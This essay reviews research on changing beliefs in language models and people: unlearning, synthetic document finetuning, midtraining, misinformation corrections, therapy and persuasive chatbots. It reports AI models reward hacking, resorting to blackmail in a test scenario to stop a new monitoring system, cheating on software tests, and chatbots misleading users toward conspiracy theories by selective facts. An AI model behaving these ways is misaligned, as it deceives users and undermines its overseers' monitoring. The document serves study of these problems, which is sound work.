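*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the weakness to the model's activations. Existing methods mainly separate the unwanted knowledge from the rest along the directions in which activations vary most, and retraining easily reverses those changes. A new method that also makes changes along less prominent directions left models with much less knowledge of cyberattacks after retraining. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the weakness to methods that teach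 a model to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and reports that its alternative also resists retraining better.

These methods may remove more of the knowledge, or they may just hide it better. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered the knowledge after trying enough training settings. Better hiding may be good enough for a developer worried about misuse, but we learn less from it about whether the old knowledge is gone.

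### A new opinion and an old association

Retraining can also test whether a model has really adopted a new belief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) did this with a belief about *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Earlier research had found that models that learn to reward hack can also become worse in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users or helping with harmful plans, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. This is likely because models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character.

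The effect largely disappears if the prompt during training says that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. Models trained with such *inoculation prompts* still cheat, but otherwise behave about as well as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief implanted beforehand would give the same protection. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents they had generated, in which reward hacking helps developers find flaws in their tests and is compatible with good behaviour.

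The new belief passed every behavioural test, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The model stated the belief when asked directly and used it in related tasks. It also kept the belief more often than the original model did when the researchers told it to doubt what it had been taught or had another model argue against the belief. It judged examples of reward hacking, including its own, more favourably.

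The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming problems that rewarded cheating. They scored its general behaviour from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, by averaging eight ratings from simulated conversations and the results of two scenarios that tempted the model to harm someone. If the new belief had replaced the old association, learning to cheat should have made little difference to this score. But the four SDF models that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without SDF scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five gives a difference this large, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008.

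Before any reinforcement learning, SDF had already changed behaviour in one scenario, where a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a new monitoring system. The SDF model's rate of bad behaviour was about 0.9, compared with almost zero for the original model. The table leaves this scenario out.

| Model | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after learning to reward hack | Increase |
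|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without SDF | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama with SDF | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

When the SDF model trained on versions of the problems it could not cheat on, its score rose only to 0.334. So most of the increase came from learning to reward hack, not from reinforcement learning in general.

Jose and Stastny also ran a positive control to check whether SDF can influence later training at all. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. The original model had no strong association between reward hacking and consequentialism, and learning to cheat did not make it noticeably more consequentialist. A model trained on the documents did become more consequentialist when it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association that shapes later learning, but does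 not easily override an existing one.

The SDF models ended up worse than the models without SDF, so the old association between reward hacking and misalignment may have grown stronger. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened it. A document arguing that reward hacking is harmless usually has to mention the fear that it isn't. Mayne and colleagues found that a model can learn a connection from documents that deny it, and something similar may have happened here.

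The implanted belief may also have been the wrong one. The sample document praises systems that find loopholes and report them to their developers, while training rewarded a model just for using loopholes. A model could accept everything in that document and still regard silent cheating as bad. However, the SDF model rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific behaviour, or many more documents, might have worked better, and that they tested only one model and one set of problems.

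Still, the results show a weakness in the usual tests of belief depth. Those tests measure what a model says and does with a belief now, but the effect of later training also depends on which traits the model associates with each other. Something similar could happen to a person who sincerely decides that small lies at work are harmless, tells a lot of them, and becomes less honest with friends as well.

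### When a few examples change the choice

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied the opposite case, in which a model's choices changed but its statements did not. *Midtraining* is further training on documents, after a model's initial general training and before it learns to act as an assistant. Some developers hope to use it to teach a model good motives that will guide what it learns later.

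The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter requires it to choose among qualified crews by rules of fairness, starting with whichever has had the fewest voyages that year. The alternative is to hire the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of the model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about assistants that follow the charter, another on documents about assistants that maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text.

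All three copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. In another version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the two choices differed and the assistant hired the cheapest crew. In a third version, the assistant followed the charter in those 164 cases. The table shows how often each model then followed the charter in new cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest.

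| Midtraining documents | No conflicting examples | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

Midtraining had a very large effect when fine-tuning included no conflicting examples. But 164 conflicting examples, 2% of the fine-tuning data, were enough to reduce the charter model's fair choices from 90% to 13%. This is less strange than it sounds, because the other 98% gave no information about which motive to follow. The conflicting examples were the only direct evidence the model had during fine-tuning, and they all supported the same motive.

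The later examples also did not remove every trace of the midtraining. The charter model still made the fair choice 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the model midtrained on unrelated text. Midtraining on profit was harder to override. After 164 examples in favour of the charter, that model made the fair choice only 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the model with unrelated midtraining. Baines and colleagues trained just one model for most conditions, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

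After the conflicting examples, the charter model usually hired the cheapest crew, but it seemed unchanged in conversation. With or without those examples, it knew the charter's rules about equally well, recited them when asked how it would pick a crew, and said it preferred following rules to making a profit.

This need not mean that the model's factual beliefs changed. It retained its knowledge of what the charter required, but the charter had less effect on its choices. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a Gemma model with reinforcement learning and could read its reasoning. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases from the midtraining documents, and then picked the cheapest one anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

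Midtraining was also a weak way to teach rules that later examples never showed. In one test, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining on all seven raised GLM's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-weight Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. Another test trained models on text about an invented version of the programming language Python, then trained them to use half of its unusual rules. As this second stage went on, the models used the other half less.

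### Midtraining that survived

Baines and colleagues cite two other studies that found longer-lasting effects. In Kutasov and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow improved its behaviour in unfamiliar tasks, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues (2026) found that midtraining can influence what a model learns from later examples. According to Jose and Stastny, the documents in that study linked two unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. When the researchers then trained the model to have one trait, it tended to acquire the other.

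The evidence is mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after a model was trained to reason, and that midtraining did not clearly improve the model's behaviour in more realistic tests. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but these were weaker when a model was under pressure or when later training conflicted with its midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that midtraining could affect what a model learned later, depending on the training settings and on cues in the prompt.

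Midtraining may mainly settle questions that later training leaves open, which would explain many of these results. Neither Li and colleagues' cheese documents nor Jose and Stastny's documents about consequentialists had to overcome an older association. The effect of Baines and colleagues' charter lasted while the examples were neutral but mostly disappeared once a few of them contradicted it. This would not explain why Korbak and colleagues' effects faded under training meant to teach reasoning rather than to oppose the documents.

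It also leaves open whether the overridden motive is still in the model. Baines and colleagues could test this by taking the charter model that had switched to the cheapest crew and training it on a few fair choices. If it needed fewer examples to follow the charter than a model that had never read about the charter, that would show the old motive had survived. A similar test would work for implanted facts. Researchers could use SDF to replace 20 true facts with false ones, retrain the model on ten of the true facts, and ask about the other ten. If the model recovered those too, that would show SDF had suppressed the true facts without erasing them.

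## Revising false or harmful beliefs on purpose

Most of the experiments so far changed beliefs to learn how belief works. Doctors, therapists and AI developers want the change itself, so they have to decide how much is enough. A doctor may be satisfied if a patient who was sure that a vaccine was dangerous now has only a few doubts and agrees to get it. A developer who updates a fact in a language model will probably want the old answer gone completely.

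### Do corrections of scientific misinformation work?

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín combined 205 effects from studies on correcting misinformation about science, covering 60,861 people. They concluded that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43, so it could have been zero. After they corrected some errors, the analysis included 245 effects, with an average of 0.11.

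*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) objects that this average combines two different effects. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) makes the same objection, using the example of a study that shows people fake evidence that eating ants cures COVID and then tells them it is false. Suppose the average belief starts at 30 out of 100, rises to 70 with the fake evidence and falls to 50 after the correction. The *correction effect* is the fall of 20 points. The *persistence effect* is the 20 points of false belief that remain above the starting level, and it enters the meta-analysis with a minus sign. The average of 20 and −20 is zero, although the correction removed half of the false belief that the fake evidence had added. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, then averages the five pounds lost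 with the five not lost and concludes that the diet did nothing.

If *B* is the belief at the start, *M* the belief after the misinformation and *C* the belief after the correction, the average of the two effects is

½ [(*M* − *C*) − (*C* − *B*)] = (*M* + *B*)/2 − *C*

The result is zero when the correction brings belief exactly halfway back. If belief had fallen only from 70 to 54, the result would be −4, even though the correction had reduced belief by 16 points.

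In the corrected data, both effects are clearly different from zero. Chan and Albarracín put the correction effect at 0.39 and the persistence effect at 0.34, while Simmons gets 0.48 and 0.39 with a different statistical model. With a correction effect of 0.39, the average person who received a correction would believe the claim less strongly than about 65% of people who saw only the misinformation. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages because the studies behind them differ so much.

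In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defended their method, saying that debunking a belief means showing it to be false, not just making people believe it less, and that they never claimed corrections had no effect. Only 28% of the experiments measured both the effect of corrections and the persistence of misinformation, so combining the two measures let them use more of the evidence. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Researchers who study corrections may leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave out cases where little of the misinformation persisted. The combined results looked more balanced.

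The distinction between reducing and eliminating a belief is reasonable, but the combined measure doesn't test for elimination. A correction that removed 60% of a false belief would score above zero, and the persistence effect alone would better measure what remained. The two publication biases would cancel out only if they were equally strong. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and confirmed its main results, though some of their further checks gave different results. But repeating the calculation can't show whether the two effects should be combined.

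The wording has probably misled some readers. By Butler and colleagues' count, 18 of 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis used it to say that corrections of scientific misinformation do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín accept only six of the 18, mostly because they think the others were describing the debunking effect. But one paper they ruled out says that debunking was "unsuccessful in reducing misperceptions", which the correction effect contradicts.

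The two sides disagree much less about the facts. Butler and colleagues write that corrections often reduce the effects of misinformation but rarely eliminate them. Albarracín and one of the critics, Swire-Thompson, co-wrote a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). Chan and Albarracín add that a small reduction in these effects may not change what people do. That is a fair concern, but researchers should address it by measuring behavior.

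### Making corrections work better

According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*, Chan recommends making corrections detailed, familiarizing the audience with the topic, and keeping politics out of it. If a topic is already politically divisive, she suggests writing the correction to fit the reader's politics. This advice comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, so it is less certain than the result of an experiment that varied only how detailed the correction was.

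There is good evidence that explaining why a misconception is wrong helps reduce it. A *refutation text* states the misconception, says that it is false and gives the scientific account. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) combined 294 effects in *The Effectiveness of Refutation Text in Confronting Scientific Misconceptions* and found that these texts consistently reduced misconceptions more than other texts did. This doesn't conflict with Chan and Albarracín's result, because Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues compared refutation texts with other texts and did not test whether any of the misconception remained.

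A correction that states a false claim could also spread the claim to people who have never heard it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found no sign that such corrections made people rely on the claim more, but after a week the corrections no longer reduced reliance on it. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* found that accuracy reminders can make a correction's effect last longer.

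A correction that appeals to scientists is also unlikely to persuade people whose main doubt is whether to trust scientists. *When scientific sources fail to convince* (Lande-Brenner, Ecker and Mayo, 2026) simulated a WhatsApp conversation about COVID-19 vaccines. A correction that cited science backfired in early 2021, when there was a lot of uncertainty about the vaccines, and had no effect on vaccine sceptics in 2024. Encouraging people to think in terms of evidence made such corrections more effective.

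### Helping a better memory win

A belief such as "I am a failure" can rest on things that happened, so therapists can't correct it the way they would correct a false claim about vaccines. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* summarises Aaron Beck's theory of depression, in which people have lasting negative beliefs about themselves, the world and the future. Stress activates these beliefs, which then cause negative thoughts and other symptoms. Cognitive behavioural therapy has patients question their negative thoughts and become more active. It might change the underlying beliefs, or only deactivate them for a while and leave the person vulnerable to another episode of depression.

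Brewin (2015), in *Reconsolidation versus retrieval competition*, considers *retrieval competition* the more plausible account of how therapy works. On this account, therapy strengthens positive memories so that they are more likely to come to mind, and leaves negative ones unchanged. He argues against assuming that therapy rewrites old memories while they are briefly unstable.

Suppose criticism at work can remind a woman of either losing a job or a project that went well, and her chance of recalling each memory equals its share of their combined strength. If the bad memory has a strength of 3 and the good one a strength of 1, she thinks of losing the job 75% of the time. If therapy raises the good memory's strength to 6, that chance falls to 33%, even though the bad memory is just as strong. If a new humiliation then doubled the bad memory's strength, the chance would rise to 50%. The numbers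 are invented, but they illustrate how someone can recover and still be at risk of relapse, much as fear of a tone can return after extinction.

*Preventive cognitive therapy* aims to prevent relapse in people who have recovered from depression by challenging unhelpful beliefs, strengthening positive memories and making a personal prevention plan. *Neurocognitive Mechanisms of Preventive Cognitive Therapy as Relapse Prevention* (van Tol, van Kleef and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the therapy's benefits lasted for up to 20 years. In their own trial, the researchers assigned 50 people who had recovered from repeated depression and were taking no medication to either eight sessions of the therapy or a waiting list.

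By the follow-up three months later, four of the 25 people on the waiting list had become depressed again, compared with none of the 22 people analysed in the therapy group. The researchers report a 0.02 probability that a difference this large would arise by chance, but their test is unreliable with so few cases. If four of these 47 people were going to relapse whatever happened, chance alone would put all four on the waiting list about 7% of the time. Six people also dropped out of the therapy group. The researchers say that those who dropped out had reported worsening symptoms, so losing them may have made the therapy look better than it was.

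After therapy, people had more positive general thoughts about themselves when they imagined pleasant situations. The therapy had no detectable effect on their dysfunctional attitudes, their rumination or their negative associations with themselves on an Implicit Association Test. Van Tol and colleagues say this fits Brewin's account, because positive thinking increased while negative thinking stayed the same. But if people were now retrieving positive memories instead of negative ones, we would also expect them to have fewer negative thoughts in unpleasant situations, and the researchers didn't find this. The therapy may help mainly by teaching people how to respond to negative thoughts, or the trial may have been too small to detect a reduction in them.

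Other research suggests that a negative memory can itself change. In the four experiments of *Finding positive meaning in memories of negative events adaptively updates memory*, people who looked for something positive in a bad memory recalled it with more positive feelings and details, even two months later. This happened only if they were first reminded of the memory and were tested at least a day later, as reconsolidation theory predicts. Brewin could reply that people had stored a second, more positive version, which then came to mind more easily.

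Practising positive recall may not be enough to change harmful beliefs. In *Effectiveness of memory bias modification in reducing depression and rumination symptoms*, a pilot study of people with mild depression, two training sessions helped participants remember the positive words they had practised. Compared with neutral training, the sessions did not significantly reduce their depression or help them recall more positive memories of their own lives. People may not recall words they learned in a laboratory when someone criticises their work.

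### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

Conversations with AI can also give people false beliefs. In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory, whereas in the original conspiracy dialogues the AI had only argued against people's theories. The table shows the average change in belief.

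| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o that had no accuracy instruction were about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it, but arguing against a theory produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People in the first two experiments thought the model promoting the theory gave better arguments and more new information. But across all four experiments combined, excluding conversations where the model had not followed its instructions, people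 preferred the model that argued against the theory.

Afterwards, the researchers told people that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to correct its false claims. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for the claim, and 10% sure after the correction. In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its original level.

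So these corrections fully met the stricter standard in the dispute over scientific misinformation. But the beliefs were only minutes old, and people learned that their source had deceived them. The study doesn't show how they would have answered a month later, when some might have forgotten the correction.

The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by about two thirds without clearly weakening the debunking. Belief rose less partly because GPT-4o now failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because the facts it presented led it to argue the other way. Even when it argued for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard version. When GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory without this instruction, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so belief fell by 14 points on average.

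People were more cautious in public than in private. In the last experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, which could have been due to chance, even though private belief had risen a lot. Measuring only what people were willing to post would have missed most of the harm.

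### Damage beyond the intended belief

Developers can change a model's beliefs much more directly, but they can also change beliefs they didn't mean to. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, examined a side effect of synthetic document finetuning (SDF) that they call *reality drift*. A model trained on documents about some invented companies or people also starts to treat unrelated invented things as real.

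The researchers asked models to complete sentences about whether something was real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They used real things such as penicillin, well-known fiction such as the *Millennium Falcon*, and names they had made up, such as the drug tavoxidine. SDF usually trains a model that has already learned to act as an assistant. After this training, the probability Qwen3-14B assigned to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%, even though none of the documents were about it.

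Nutter and colleagues suspected that SDF was interfering with what the model had learned when it became an assistant. So they trained the *base model*, the version from before that stage, on the documents. They then added the resulting weight change to the finished model, a method they call *grafting*:

θ(grafted) = θ(finished) + [θ(base, after the documents) − θ(base)]

θ stands for the model's weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and training on the documents raises it to 0.55, the change is 0.05. Grafting adds this change to the same weight in the finished model, so a value of 0.62 becomes 0.67.

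The table gives results for Qwen3-14B. Except for the two fiction examples, the results are averages over four sets of documents, each meant to teach a different behaviour.

| Measure | Original model | SDF on the finished model | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the things described in the documents are real | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Belief that the Tyrell Corporation is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
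| Belief that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Decisiveness of preferences, out of 100 | 65 | 33 | 45 |

The last row shows how consistently a model prefers one thing to another. If *P* is the estimated probability that it prefers *x* to *y*, its decisiveness about that pair is |2*P* − 1|. A model that picks *x* 90% of the time scores 0.8, and one that picks it 60% of the time scores 0.2. The researchers average this score over many pairs. A lower average means that the model's choices have moved closer to 50/50, not just that it now prefers different things.

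Grafting might do less damage only because the model learns less from the documents. On Llama 3.3 70B, it produced the intended behaviour much less strongly than ordinary SDF did. To check, Nutter and colleagues implanted five of Mayne and colleagues' false claims in Qwen3-14B and compared grafting with an early stage of ordinary SDF, when the model believed the claims about as much as the grafted model did. Grafting still did less damage, so weaker learning can't explain its whole advantage. The gap between the model's belief in real things and in made-up ones was 87 points originally, 81 after grafting and 60 after ordinary SDF. Decisiveness fell from 65 to 60 with grafting and to 33 with SDF.

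In the model's answers, the drift made invented things more believable, but in its activations, probes mainly showed real things looking less real. The average probe score for real things fell from 76% to 60% after ordinary SDF and to 67% after grafting, while the score for invented things rose only from 45% to 50% and 48%, respectively. By both measures, the model distinguished less well between real and invented things. The probes may also have become less reliable after the training.

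A simpler remedy is to start each document with a marker, as Slocum and colleagues did. The marker reduced belief in made-up things after ordinary SDF from 59% to 28%, but the model also showed the intended behaviour less.

### What developers want to change

One obvious use of SDF is to update a model's facts, for example after a regulator approves a new medicine. Reality drift would be a serious problem here, because a model that had learned about one new drug might also become more likely to believe that tavoxidine, which doesn't exist, is real. Losing the ability to recognise made-up drugs would be worse for a patient than missing the update.

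Developers also use documents to teach values. Ideally, they would include the documents in midtraining, but they would then have to repeat all the later training, which is slow and expensive. Grafting lets them preview the result first. Nutter and colleagues tested this with Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion weights, using a version that other researchers had midtrained on documents about good values. After assistant training, this version used blackmail in 31.5% of runs of a test scenario, compared with 37% for a model trained without the documents. Grafting the documents' effect onto the second model reduced its rate to 1.2%.

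This doesn't mean that grafting teaches values better, because the midtrained model's values had to survive later training, which can override them, while the grafted model received its values after that training. Before that training, the midtrained model never used blackmail. A developer who relied on the preview could therefore overestimate how much would survive.

The third use is to build *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study it or test whether others can find it. The four behaviours in the table's experiments came from a set of these models, including one that promotes itself and one that cheats on software tests. Ordinary SDF can make the results of such an experiment hard to interpret. If a model trained to lie about one subject also lies about others, the lying may have generalised, or the training may have damaged the model's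 ability to tell what is true.

Grafting can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making harmful training look harmless. When the researchers trained the base model on conversations containing bad medical advice and added the resulting weight change to the finished model, that model showed almost none of the broader bad behaviour that ordinary training caused. When they added three times the weight change, the behaviour appeared in about 16% of answers.

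### Giving reasons and bypassing them

People can check a reason and reject it, but other methods bypass their judgement. If a drug could weaken a fear after someone was reminded of it, it would do so whether or not the fear was justified. Whether a method lets people judge for themselves seems to be the main ethical difference between persuasion and manipulation, although real attempts to change minds often involve some of both.

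One useful test is whether a new belief would survive if the person learned exactly how they came to hold it. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments, belief in the theories the model had promoted fell sharply when people learned that it had misled them. The effects of debunking remained after a similar follow-up conversation.

Accurate statements are not enough to pass this test. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.5 points, and a version instructed to be accurate raised it by 5.1 points. The model could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, which the researchers call *paltering*, and checking each sentence separately would find little wrong. So an honest persuader also has to care whether the overall impression is true.

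Debunking can be one-sided too. Costello, Rabb and colleagues told their model to persuade people to drop their theories, so it argued for a conclusion the researchers had already chosen. That is easier to defend when the conclusion is well supported. But in the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, an automated fact-check rated about 2% of participants' theories as true, and a model told to argue against one of these would be misleading people. After the first attempt on Trump's life, the model also depended on a list of facts the researchers gathered from several major news outlets, because it had no other knowledge of the event. The researchers advise others to record when they compiled such a list and to include rumours from across the political spectrum, which at least lets critics see what information the model had.

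Albarracín's team has studied an approach called *bypassing*, which strengthens other beliefs instead of confronting the false one. For example, if a patient believes a rumour that a vaccine causes infertility, a doctor might not mention the rumour and instead explain how many deaths the vaccine prevents. This still appeals to the patient's judgement, since preventing deaths is a real reason to have the vaccine. Bypassing may be kinder and more effective than arguing, but the patient still believes the rumour and may pass it on to a friend who is trying to have a child.

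Changing a patient's beliefs in therapy is ethical largely because the patient consents. Patients ask for help with a belief that hurts them, know what the therapist is trying to do and can stop. If Brewin is right, therapy changes which memories come to mind rather than what the patient has evidence for. This need not be manipulation, because someone with depression may already be remembering a biased selection of their life. Helping them recall a project that really went well corrects that bias, whereas making up a success would deceive them.

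People using a chatbot may not know that anyone is trying to change their minds. People who trusted AI more were also more easily persuaded by it, in either direction. A company that earned its users' trust by being accurate could therefore use that trust to mislead them. Anyone who tries to change beliefs on a large scale should at least tell people what the system is meant to do and let outsiders check its arguments.

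### Deceiving models

SDF bypasses a model's judgement almost by design. The model learns to predict the documents whether any arguments in them are good or bad, and Mayne and colleagues found that it can adopt a claim even when every document says the claim is false. However, a model gets its ordinary beliefs from the same kind of training, so SDF can't be wrong just because it changes a model without persuading it. Using SDF to implant something false is the part that needs defending.

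The main argument for deceiving a model is that some safety tests work only if the model doesn't know it is being tested. Psychologists sometimes deceive participants for the same reason, then tell them the truth afterward. With a model, researchers can deceive a copy and leave the original untouched. They can also undo a graft exactly by subtracting the weight change, if they haven't trained the model further, whereas nobody can restore a person to how they were before an experiment.

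Implanting false beliefs also has a practical drawback, because later models may learn about it from published research. If a developer then truthfully told a model that a situation was real, or that it would not be harmed for reporting a mistake, the model would have good reason to doubt it. Developers could limit this damage by implanting false beliefs only in research copies, saying publicly when they do it, and promising never to deceive models about certain subjects. The promise would help only if developers kept it, and it would rule out some useful tests.

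Deception also wrongs the model if it has interests that a false belief could harm, but nobody knows how to tell whether it has such interests. The risk to users is clearer. Someone who asks a released model for a cake recipe has not agreed to take part in an experiment, so researchers should not release models with implanted falsehoods.
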